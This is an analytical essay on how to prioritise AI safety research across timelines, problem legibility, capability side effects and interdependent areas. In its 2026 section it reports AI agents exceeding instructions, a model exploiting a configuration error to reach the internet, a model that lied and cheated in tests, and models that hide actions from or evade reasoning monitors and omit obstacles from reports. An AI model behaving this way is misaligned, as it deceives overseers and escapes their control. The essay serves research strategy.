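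The estimate that later AI would receive ten times as much work dates from when very few people worked on AI safety. It needs to be replaced with a forecast based on the present field of about 600 technical researchers, its growth rate, and whatever AI agents will add. Relevance has probably shifted in favour of early AI, because researchers can now experiment on systems that may be direct ancestors of the dangerous ones. The ratio of past work may have reversed. In 2015 the institute's researchers thought later AI had received about three times as much work as early AI, but much of the research since then has been on current models. If early AI has now received three times as much work as later AI (an invented figure), Ord's probabilities give $2.6\times\frac13=0.87$ in the growth model, which still puts later AI slightly ahead.

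The 20-year boundary is also less useful than it was, because people who disagree about strategy today mostly disagree about what happens within those 20 years. Cotton-Barratt's method works with any boundary, so we can use five years and divide the chance that transformative AI arrives by then by the chance that it arrives later. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, so his ratio is about 0.25. Kokotajlo's median falls within the five years, so his ratio is above 1. Their ratios differ by a factor of at least four, although both call their forecasts uncertain.

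### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

In AI safety, a person's "timelines" are their beliefs about how long it will be until AI reaches a given milestone. People who would give short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies usually reason as Cotton-Barratt did, and add that AI is more likely to seize control if it arrives while the world is unprepared. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, objects that this argument leaves out how valuable the future would be if AI were prevented from seizing control.

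The note compares how much good an action would do if AI were doing all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover as a product of four probabilities. The first four rows are Taylor's.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
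| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill's product | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future goes best if AI arrives in 2035. In 2027, a sudden jump in software could let one company or government dominate everyone else. By 2045, China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and both think a Chinese lead would make power more likely to end up in very few hands. They multiply their estimates to get a value for each date. MacAskill's products are about a quarter of Taylor's, but this doesn't affect the ratios between dates. A future that follows AI in 2035 is worth 1.3 times as much as one that follows AI in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.5 times on MacAskill's.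 (The note prints Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16, so her 2035 future is worth 1.75 times her 2045 future, not 1.93 times.) Both say they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

On this estimate, a person should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more if it arrives then than if it arrives in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately could do this. They doubt that funders could, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, whereas by 2035 there would be more organisations to fund and perhaps AI workers to hire. People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should tentatively aim at 2045, because a takeover is less likely on longer timelines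 and humanity is therefore more likely to benefit from the improvement.

The best reply is that crowding matters more than the difference in the value of the future. If total work on AI safety grows at 21% a year, as the number of technical staff has, it will be 4.6 times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of work done now therefore adds 4.6 times as much to the chance of success in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario. After dividing by 1.3 or 1.5 to account for the difference in the value of the future, work on the 2027 scenario still has about three times the leverage, so the 2035 scenario deserves more attention only if it is more than about three times as likely.

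That is a strong argument for a person whose work could be ready in time, and Forethought largely agrees in that case, but it doesn't help someone who needs a year of training first. And 2035 may well be three times as likely as 2027, since even Kokotajlo gives 2027 only about a 10% chance. For takeover work, the argument supports dates a few years out better than it supports 2027.

Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that nobody should hold either short or long timelines, and people should instead spread their probability widely and plan for the whole range. He thinks the world does too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against this and may even be betting on it. As a result, they probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to have an effect, such as founding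 a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

But that 20% discount is too small if the early-AI case is more neglected. Suppose a unit of work does four times as much good if AI comes within five years as it does otherwise. A project that helps in both cases scores $0.2\times4+0.8\times1=1.6$, while the book scores 0.8. The book therefore has to be twice as good as the alternative to be worth choosing, rather than 1.25 times as good. Ord accepts that neglectedness adds a multiplier of this kind and that it is sometimes the larger effect. He also says that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, so many slow projects could still be worth choosing even if they have to be twice as good.

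Whether there is still room for slow projects depends on the forecast. In the EA Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter agrees that the distribution should be broad but gives a 50% chance that AI automates all AI research and development within five years. With the same multiplier of four, a slow project then has to be five times as good as a fast one. The commenter adds that research aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while research aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. Ord's description of 2035 is a reason to doubt that short-timelines research stays useful. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and in another nine years the technology, leading companies and governments that researchers now take for granted could be replaced.

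Nobody seems to know how the community divides its effort between timelines. Another commenter disputes Ord's claim that the community already hedges against early AI, saying that much research on problems other than alignment implicitly assumes there will be time to solve them. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much effort goes towards each timeline. He also thinks people with the same forecasts should specialise. Staff at leading AI companies are well placed to prepare for very short timelines, and a pupil at school should prepare for longer ones.

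### Agent foundations against evaluations

The dispute matters most when comparing areas whose results take very different lengths of time to become useful. Evaluators can test a model before its release and report their findings to the developer within weeks. Agent foundations probably has the most serial depth of any area, and it may need decades of human work before anyone can apply it to a real system. Someone who expects AI within five years would seem to have no reason to choose it.

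Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that there is still reason to do long-horizon research even if the risk arrives soon. AIs may be able to continue research that humans leave unfinished, and even a very incomplete theory could help people direct that work. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies to agent foundations in particular, and less to interpretability, which more plausibly has short-term uses.

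In reply to Nesov, the commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but estimates that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Theorists could have spent the same hours on present systems or on policy, and a mistaken theory might mislead the AI researchers. Nikola Jurkovic adds that someone has to set the AI researchers to work on the theory, so the theorists need to convince the companies that it's worth pursuing. John Wentworth answers that outsiders can do this themselves with public models. That requires companies to keep selling access to models about as good as the ones they use internally, and outsiders to be able to afford enough computing power.

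An example with invented numbers shows where the ranking changes. The first two columns give the good done by one more researcher-year.

| | AI within five years | AI later | Total at 20% early | Total at 50% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Agent foundations, tenfold loss if early | 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.75 |
| Agent foundations, no loss if early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Agent foundations ranks first at Ord's 20% and evaluations rank first at the commenter's 50%, whether or not Charbel-Raphaël is right. The two areas rank equally at a probability of 24% if agent foundations suffers the tenfold loss, and at 37.5% if AI researchers can take over the theory with no loss. So Nesov's argument could decide the ranking for someone whose forecast is between 24% and 37.5%, but the forecast matters more for most people.

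The score of 2 for evaluations after five years may be too low. A test for one generation of models soon goes out of date, but the people who built it can build the next one, and its results may redirect other researchers for years. Ord would count that as course setting. A funder who thinks early AI is unlikely might still pay for evaluations, but should prefer teams that develop general testing methods to teams that only check the next release.

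Similar differences exist within other areas. An interpretability method that works only on today's architecture is useful mainly if advanced AI arrives early, while one that would work on many kinds of network keeps more of its value if the architecture changes. Research into which values AI systems should have mostly improves the future if a takeover is avoided, so by Forethought's reasoning it does more good on longer timelines. Anyone who wants to start such a field may still have to begin now, because recruiting and training its first researchers will take years.

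## When safety research could make the outcome worse

The comparisons so far have counted every solved safety problem as a gain. McAleese (2022) states that assumption in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He calls an action robustly positive if it is very likely to help in a wide range of scenarios. He excludes speeding up AI because it leaves less time to make AI safe. He also excludes slowing it down, since other dangerous technologies may arrive in the meantime, or computing power may get so cheap that many groups can build a dangerous system. He thinks safety research qualifies because it is "unlikely to backfire and increase existential risk".

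McAleese also estimates how much delaying superintelligent AI would reduce risk. He guesses that one built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. A year's delay also leaves more time for other catastrophes, but nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar dangers add only about 0.003 points. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08 points a year if the risk is the same every year. The net reduction is therefore about 0.9 points for each year of delay. By these figures, if a piece of safety research led companies to deploy dangerous AI a year sooner, it would have to remove more than 0.9 points of risk to do more good than harm.

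### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks a lot of safety research uses up time in this way. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system before it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving it.

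Suppose leaders would keep a system back until somebody solved a legible problem. A researcher who solves it early brings deployment forward, which leaves everyone less time for the illegible problems. The early solution doesn't prevent a disaster, because the leaders wouldn't have deployed the system with the problem unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, much like work on making AI more capable.

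His examples of legible problems include AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons on request, or that say they want humans to go extinct. He gave no illegible examples in the original post, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it. After many requests he published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which includes these:

- Human morality often comes out of status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results.
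- AI could give people enormous power, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and the power might corrupt their values or reveal that they were bad all along.
- AI systems could manipulate people, even without intending to.
- Once AI makes it easy to coordinate very large organisations, wealth and power may concentrate in a few of them.
- AI systems may be bad at philosophy at a time when people rely on them for safety research and for decisions about the long-run future. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, takes up the question of whether this ability must lag behind coding and mathematics.

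A company could easily miss all of these before a release. In several, the AI system does what its user wants, so a test for disobedience would find nothing wrong.

Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that this matters more than working directly on either legible or illegible problems. He feels somewhat hopeless about doing it for the whole list. As a shortcut, he suggests persuading leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they stop treating the visible ones as a complete checklist.

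### A small model of waiting

Dai gives no numbers, but three are enough to test the argument. Let $q$ be the chance that leaders would wait for a solution to a given problem. Let $a$ be the risk that a solution removes if they would not have waited, and $c$ the risk added by the lost time if they would. The value of solving the problem is then

$$(1-q)\,a-q\,c.$$

Solving the problem increases risk when $q$, the chance that leaders wait, is above $a/(a+c)$. For example, if $a$ is 2 percentage points and $c$ is 0.5 (both invented values), the threshold is $q=0.8$. A solution then removes 0.75 points of risk at $q=0.5$ and adds almost 0.4 points at $q=0.95$. A person can therefore accept Dai's mechanism, believe that leaders usually wait, and still want the problem solved.

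In this model, making a problem more legible gains $(r-q)(a+c)$ if it raises the chance that leaders wait from $q$ to $r$. In the extra cases where they wait, they avoid the risk $a$ and other researchers get time worth $c$. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 gains 2 points, while solving the same problem at $q=0.1$ gains 1.75. So making a problem more legible can be worth slightly more than solving it, provided that somebody solves it during the wait.

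The harm is smaller if leaders are waiting for several solutions at once, because then only the last one to arrive affects the date. If a given problem has a one in four chance of being the last solved, the expected harm from lost time falls to 0.125 points and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

The other is that losing time does little harm if hardly anyone would have spent it on illegible problems. On McAleese's figures, half a point is about six months of alignment research on all kinds of problem. If a tenth of the benefit came from work on illegible problems, and only that tenth were lost, $c$ would be 0.05 and the threshold about 0.98. Dai himself says that researchers and funders tend to neglect these problems, which makes a few extra months less valuable.

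An item on his list supports the same conclusion. Dai thinks AI poses many separate risks, any one of which could cause a catastrophe, so short pauses do surprisingly little good compared with long ones. For example, suppose survival depends on solving three independent problems. If extra time raises the chance of solving each from 10% to 20%, the chance of solving all three rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. If it raises each from 80% to 90%, the chance of solving all three rises from 51% to 73%. When most of the problems are far from solved, losing a few months of extra time lowers the chance of survival only slightly. Dai's argument is most worrying when a single legible problem would have delayed deployment for years.

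### Would leaders really wait?

Much of the disagreement in the comments on Dai's post is about $q$. One commenter calls the premise "the halt assumption" and doubts it. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expects competition to push companies to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third points out that software companies have released unfinished products ever since they could update them online, because users find the bugs and the company can patch them later.

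Dai replies that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to hold up deployment". That is true, but the argument then applies only to problems that would stop a release, and someone has to work out which those are.

Dai's post was prompted by his unease on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter answered that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay anything because of flaws in its model spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, so without Carlsmith's work dangerous AI would arrive on the same date with a worse spec. If that is right, $q$ in the model is close to zero and the work is worth nearly all of $a$. Another commenter suggested that Carlsmith could also make illegible problems legible to his new colleagues, and Dai agreed.

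### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence than anything available when Dai wrote. OpenAI halted development of its models in July after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports a second halt in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems came up.

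OpenAI also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. Gangwar writes that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI waited despite fierce commercial competition, so $q$ is well above zero for at least some problems.

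But the waits were short. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI cut off internet access for its models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, within about a week of the announcement. Work on a visible safety problem ended the pause, which is the mechanism Dai describes.

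Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

The next release is harder to fit into the argument. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI dropped 6.1, which OpenAI had said fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. In OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles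 when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI had published these problems, so its leaders could see them, and they released the model anyway. They may have judged the remaining faults tolerable with the extra monitoring they had added. A legible problem can delay one release but not the next, and $q$ depends on how bad the problem is as well as on whether leaders understand it.

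The length of the delay affects $c$. At McAleese's rate of one point a year, a two-month delay is worth about 0.17 points and a one-week delay about 0.02. If $a$ is still 2 points, a two-month delay puts the threshold at 0.92. The 0.17 figure probably overstates the harm from ending the delay early, because holding back one version at one company delays dangerous AI in general by less than two months. Leaders seem willing to wait when the fix is quick, but Dai's argument depends on them waiting a long time.

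It also depends on their competitors waiting. Suppose three companies could each build the dangerous system, and each has an independent 90% chance of waiting (both figures are invented). The chance that all three wait is only 73%, below the 0.8 in the first example. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", but Condon notes that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. An enforceable agreement would raise $q$ and could make waits much longer, because no company would lose its place by stopping. Dai's argument could therefore become much stronger if governments agreed on a slowdown. People working for such an agreement have more reason to take the argument seriously than those who expect an unrestrained race.

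### When a visible problem leads to a hidden one

Dai restates an objection, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve a more legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. For example, training current models on human ratings is fairly legible, but it may give researchers the knowledge and skills they need for scalable alignment, methods that still work as AI becomes much more capable. If solving the legible problem removes a further $s$ points of risk in this way, its value is $(1-q)a-qc+s$. With the earlier numbers and $q=0.95$, the work does good on balance if $s$ is more than about 0.4.

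Dai questions how strong the dependency is and how promising existing approaches to scalable alignment are. He also asks whether it would be better to work on problems even less legible than scalable alignment. That is a fair question for someone choosing a topic, but it doesn't show that $s$ is small.

Another commenter thinks $s$ is often negative. He worries less about lost time than about the methods people use on legible problems, which he thinks often make illegible problems worse. His main example is again training on human ratings. This training leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss, so a model can look better while its remaining faults become harder to find.

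The same commenter distrusts Dai's argument because it has the form "if we do something good, other people will respond badly, so we shouldn't do it". His instinct is to deal with the bad response instead. Dai answers that the case against capabilities research has the same form. A more capable AI also does no harm until somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, yet few people in AI safety think this makes capabilities research harmless. The commenter sees a difference of degree, since capabilities researchers directly build the dangerous thing. I think Dai is right about the logic here, but an argument that depends on other people's decisions can fail at more points, so it deserves less weight.

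Other critics accept the mechanism but think Dai has misjudged which problems are illegible. Legibility comes in degrees and depends on the audience. Deception by AI systems may be obvious to a safety researcher, half understood by an executive and unknown to a government minister. A commenter suggests that working on a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible, since a working demonstration persuades people better than an essay. Failed research can help too, because if attackers keep bypassing a model's safeguards despite researchers' efforts to stop them, that record is a reason for caution.

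This favours research that finds problems over research that fixes them, at least where leaders would wait. Dangerous-capability evaluators can raise $q$ by showing leaders a danger they had overlooked. People who then remove that danger reduce the pressure to wait. Dai concludes that direct work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if other illegible problems remain. He thinks researchers should be ready to move on when that happens, although salaries and habits will encourage them to stay.

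Some problems may stay illegible because they don't matter very much. One commenter fears that the argument will draw scarce talent from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing". He suggests that most of the philosophy could wait until people have built an advanced AI, provided that it accepts correction. Dai's worry about human morality applies here, because somebody would still have to decide when to correct the AI and in what direction. That answers the objection for questions about who holds power and what they value, but it is less convincing for the more abstract items on the list, such as the foundations of probability theory.

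Tractability can also reverse the ranking, as Dai acknowledges when he says illegible problems are better "all else being equal". The figures in this table are invented. The last column multiplies the value of success by the chance that an extra team succeeds.

| Project | $a$ | $q$ | $c$ | Value of success | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make models refuse to help with biological weapons | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 40% | −0.10 |
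| Keep agents within their permissions | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Make AI systems good at philosophy | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Show leaders that AI is bad at philosophy, raising $q$ to 0.25 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.05 |

The partly legible problem ranks first because the team has a reasonable chance of solving it and leaders might not wait for a solution. The two philosophy projects are close in value, and which is better depends on whether the problem is easier to solve or to explain. The first row counts only existential risk, so someone who also wants to prevent ordinary terrorist attacks might still rank that project first.

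### Research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can also make danger arrive sooner in a more direct way, by making AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality. General capability can make a system safer, since a more intelligent system avoids some mistakes, but it also makes the system better at doing harm. They therefore advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and they advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all.

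Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples show how easily safety research can also make models more capable. Researchers may train a model on users' preferences in the hope of teaching it human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training also makes the model smarter. The two suggest teaching it about more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. Work on truthfulness has the same problem, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend making models more truthful by improving their honesty and their calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

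To check for a side effect, they tell researchers to measure both the safety property their work is meant to improve and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those the model saw in training. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a method that simply makes a classifier more accurate will improve its detection score, but only by as much as one would expect from ordinary progress. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

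Suppose each one-point rise in accuracy usually comes with a 0.8-point rise in detection. One method raises accuracy by 5 points and detection by 4. That is the rise in detection we would expect from the accuracy gain alone, so the method adds no safety beyond what more accurate models would bring. A second method raises detection by 4 points and leaves accuracy unchanged, so its whole gain is extra safety. A paper that reported only the detection scores would make the two methods look equally good.

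Some safety researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study many important problems without them, and can wait for the rest of the field to build such models, since capabilities research is not neglected. Some organisations also say they must race ahead because their motives are purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

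They consider the fear that safety work will give people a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. In 2022 they answered that many companies plainly lacked a credible safety effort, but that the field should be on guard in future. This doesn't answer Dai's argument, which applies even if nobody is deceived. Leaders may correctly believe that a legible problem is solved and deploy a system that is dangerous for another reason.

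The test for side effects can't detect that danger either. A perfect method for making models refuse to help with biological weapons would pass, because it would leave their accuracy on ordinary tasks unchanged. But if that problem was the last thing holding up a release, the method would still make deployment happen sooner. Anyone who worries about both effects when choosing a research area has to estimate $q$ and $c$ without relying on a benchmark.

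McAleese's guess can be used to estimate roughly how much the capability side effect should count. If a year's work by about 600 safety researchers removes one point of risk, each researcher removes 1/600 of a point on average. Suppose that 10,000 people work on making AI more capable (an invented figure), and that the side effects of one safety researcher's work advance capabilities as much as a year's work by $k$ of those people. That brings dangerous AI forward by about $k/10{,}000$ of a year, which adds $k/10{,}000$ of a point of risk. The two effects cancel when $k$ is about 17. If one more safety researcher removes only a third as much risk as the average one, they cancel when $k$ is between 5 and 6.

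Very few safety researchers advance capabilities as much as five full-time capabilities researchers do, so these side effects are probably minor for most projects. They matter for the rare method that every company adopts, such as training on human ratings. People in AI safety still argue about whether working on that method did more good than harm. Companies would probably have developed something similar anyway, so the early researchers only made it happen sooner.

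Too much caution can also make the outcome worse. One commenter on Dai's post claims that fear of advancing capabilities has stopped people from trying new and concrete alignment ideas, and that this has set back work on illegible problems more than it has slowed AI down. Another suspects the opposite and adds that it would be hard to study the question without bias. On the rough figures above, a researcher shouldn't abandon a promising safety idea just because it might make one model slightly more accurate, but should think much harder before publishing a technique that would make every company's product more useful.

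## How areas depend on one another and how to divide effort

A method for removing a dangerous fault from an AI model does no good if nobody finds the fault, and finding it may do little good if nobody can remove it. The value of a year's research in one area therefore depends on what researchers in other areas achieve. The three-factor formula scores each area separately, but each score is right only for one assumed state of the other areas.

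### Both areas or either one

Let $a$ be the chance that work in area A solves its part of a problem and $b$ the chance that work in area B solves its part, and assume for now that the two are independent. If preventing a catastrophe requires both, the chance of success is $ab$, so each percentage point added to $a$ raises it by $b$ points. If either is enough, the chance of success is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, and each point added to $a$ raises it by $1-b$ points. Economists call the areas complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

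The table shows how many points of overall success the world gains when A's chance rises by ten points.

| | B's chance is 0.1 | B's chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes both | 1 | 9 |
| Either is enough | 9 | 1 |

If area B's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.9, work on area A becomes nine times as valuable if both areas must succeed, but a ninth as valuable if either one is enough.

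This also affects which area should get the next team. Suppose A stands at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and a team could raise either by the same amount. If success requires both areas, the team would do nine times as much good in B, the bottleneck, but if either is enough, it would do nine times as much in A. In practice, A's advantage in the second case is smaller, because the last gains in a nearly solved area are usually the hardest to make.

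Complements can also lead separate funders to turn down good projects. With areas A and B both at 0.1, the chance of success is 1%. A project that raises either area alone to 0.9 brings the chance to 9%, a gain of 8 points. Doing both projects brings it to 81%, a gain of 80 points. If each funder could instead gain 20 points elsewhere for the same money, both will decline, and the total gain will be 40 points instead of 80. They would notice this only by assessing the two projects together.

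Success in one area is seldom independent of success in another. If existing work on A already handles the easy cases, extra work on A matters only in the harder ones, which may be hard for B too. An estimate of the value of extra work on A should then use B's chance of success in those cases, which is lower than its overall chance. This makes the extra work less valuable if a good outcome requires success in both areas and more valuable if success in either is enough.

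### Some real pairs

Evaluation and repair are mostly complements. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that once evaluators find a hazardous capability, it has to be prevented or removed, for example by training the model to forget it. They add that it may be hard to tell whether the capability is gone or just better hidden. So a repair needs an evaluation both before and after it. OpenAI's patches to its internal system lacked the second evaluation, since METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified them.

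A finding can still help when no repair exists, because the developer may hold the system back. Let $d$ be the chance that evaluators find the fault, $r$ the chance that a repair works, and $h$ the chance that the developer holds the system back if it doesn't. The chance of averting the harm is

$$d\,[\,r+(1-r)\,h\,].$$

If the developer never waits, a point added to $d$ is worth 0.1 points when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.9 points when $r$ is 0.9. If there's an even chance that the developer waits, those values become 0.55 and 0.95. The value of evaluation therefore depends much less on repair at a cautious company. Repair work is worth only half as much at such a company, because waiting is a substitute for repair, though waiting has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. AI agents that can repair well-benchmarked faults raise $r$, which makes evaluation more valuable.

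Alignment and control are closer to being substitutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds research on both. Its *Our priority research areas* describes control as preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and alignment as designing systems that don't try. Success at either would stop a given dangerous action. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance of success should therefore count a one-percentage-point increase in control's chance of success as a tenth of a point, and someone who gives alignment a 10% chance should count it as nine tenths. Two people who agree about how well control works could still rank it very differently if they disagree about alignment's chances.

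But control and alignment can fail for the same reason. UK AISI mentions models that oversee other models as one control technique. If a developer trains the overseer the same way as the system it watches, a flaw in the training may affect both. Suppose control fails 20% of the time overall but 60% of the time in the cases that extra alignment work would fix (these figures are invented). The alignment work is then worth three times as much as the independence formula implies.

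Hendrycks and colleagues write that safety requires research on all four of their problem areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They illustrate these areas with a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice covers holes in the others. One slice without a hole is enough to stop a given hazard, so two layers that could both stop the same deceptive model are substitutes for that hazard. But an aligned system might still misread a very unusual situation, or attackers might take over the software it runs on, and another layer has to deal with those hazards. Areas that deal with different hazards are complements, because a catastrophe of any kind would be enough to ruin the outcome.

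Hendrycks and Mazeika write the risk from a single hazard as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. They use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. If we take the multiplication literally, the areas are substitutes in absolute terms. For example, once monitoring has cut exposure by 90%, halving the hazard removes a tenth as much risk as it would have before.

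### From a finding to its adoption

The value of safety research also depends on work outside research, since developers still have to put the results into their products. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) sort technical safety work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They expect assessments to inform the other two and call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient.

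Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 60% chance of working on the largest models, a 20% chance of being cheap enough if it works, and a 50% chance that the developer then adopts it. The chance that it protects anyone is $0.6\times0.2\times0.5=6\%$. Adding ten points to the chance that it works raises this to 7%, while adding ten points to the chance that it is cheap enough raises it to 9%. An engineer who makes the second improvement therefore does three times as much good as a researcher who makes the first, although the researcher's work will probably lead to a better publication.

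Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes, got stuck at the second step. By 2022 it was a standard baseline in robustness research, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika reported that most deployed image classifiers did not use it because it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, made training much more expensive and was awkward to implement. They advise researchers to ask whether a method greatly reduces a model's general capability or commercial value. If it does, companies probably won't use it unless firm regulation requires it, in which case the regulation complements the research.

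A method's usefulness also depends on when it is ready. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimates that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A method that arrives after those decisions may have to wait for the next system. A crisis can make developers far more willing to change things late, as happened when OpenAI quickly overhauled its security in September 2026. But a company in a crisis can only adopt methods that someone has already made simple enough to use, so research that no developer uses now may still be useful then.

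### Turning a ranking into a division of effort

A ranking says where the next unit of work should go. It doesn't say how to divide a whole budget, and many people read it as if it did. Suppose returns are logarithmic in each area, so that $x_i$ units of effort in area $i$ are worth $w_i\ln x_i$. The weight $w_i$ combines importance and tractability, and one more unit is worth $w_i/x_i$. A division can't be the best one if a unit would do more good somewhere else, so in the best division $w_i/x_i$ is the same in every area. For a total budget $X$ that gives

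$$x_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,X.$$

Each area's share of the budget should equal its share of the weights. The table uses invented figures.

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Current effort | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Value of the next unit | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Best division of the same 100 units | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Effort after 60 well-placed extra units | 80 | 48 | 32 |

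The next five units should all go to C, the least important area. That brings C to 10 units, where the next one is worth $2/10=0.2$, the same as in B. After that, B and C should share new effort in the ratio 3 to 2, and A should get nothing until 60 units have been added in total. A is the most important area throughout, and in the best division it gets half of all effort.

Moving existing effort into the best division would add about 2.5 units of value, as much as making every area 28% larger. This gain is useful but smaller than many people might expect from correcting such a lopsided division. The weights are also hard to estimate, and someone who gets them wrong could easily move people to the wrong areas.

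The rule assumes that the areas' contributions add separately, which is not true of complements. It still applies in one important case, when success requires every area and each doubling of effort multiplies an area's chance of success by a fixed factor. The logarithm of the overall chance is then a sum of terms like $w_i\ln x_i$, so the same proportional rule gives the best division. The weights now measure only how quickly each area responds to effort, because every area is essential. There is no similar result for substitutes, and it may be better to concentrate on one of them.

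### When everyone follows the same advice

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the whole community acts on the same marginal advice, neglected problems will suddenly become overcrowded. In the example above, suppose 30 newcomers, each worth one unit of effort, all choose C because they see it is the best place. C grows from 5 units to 35, and the last arrivals add less than they would have in A. Together the 30 add 3.9 units of value, but they would have added 4.9 if they had split evenly between B and C.

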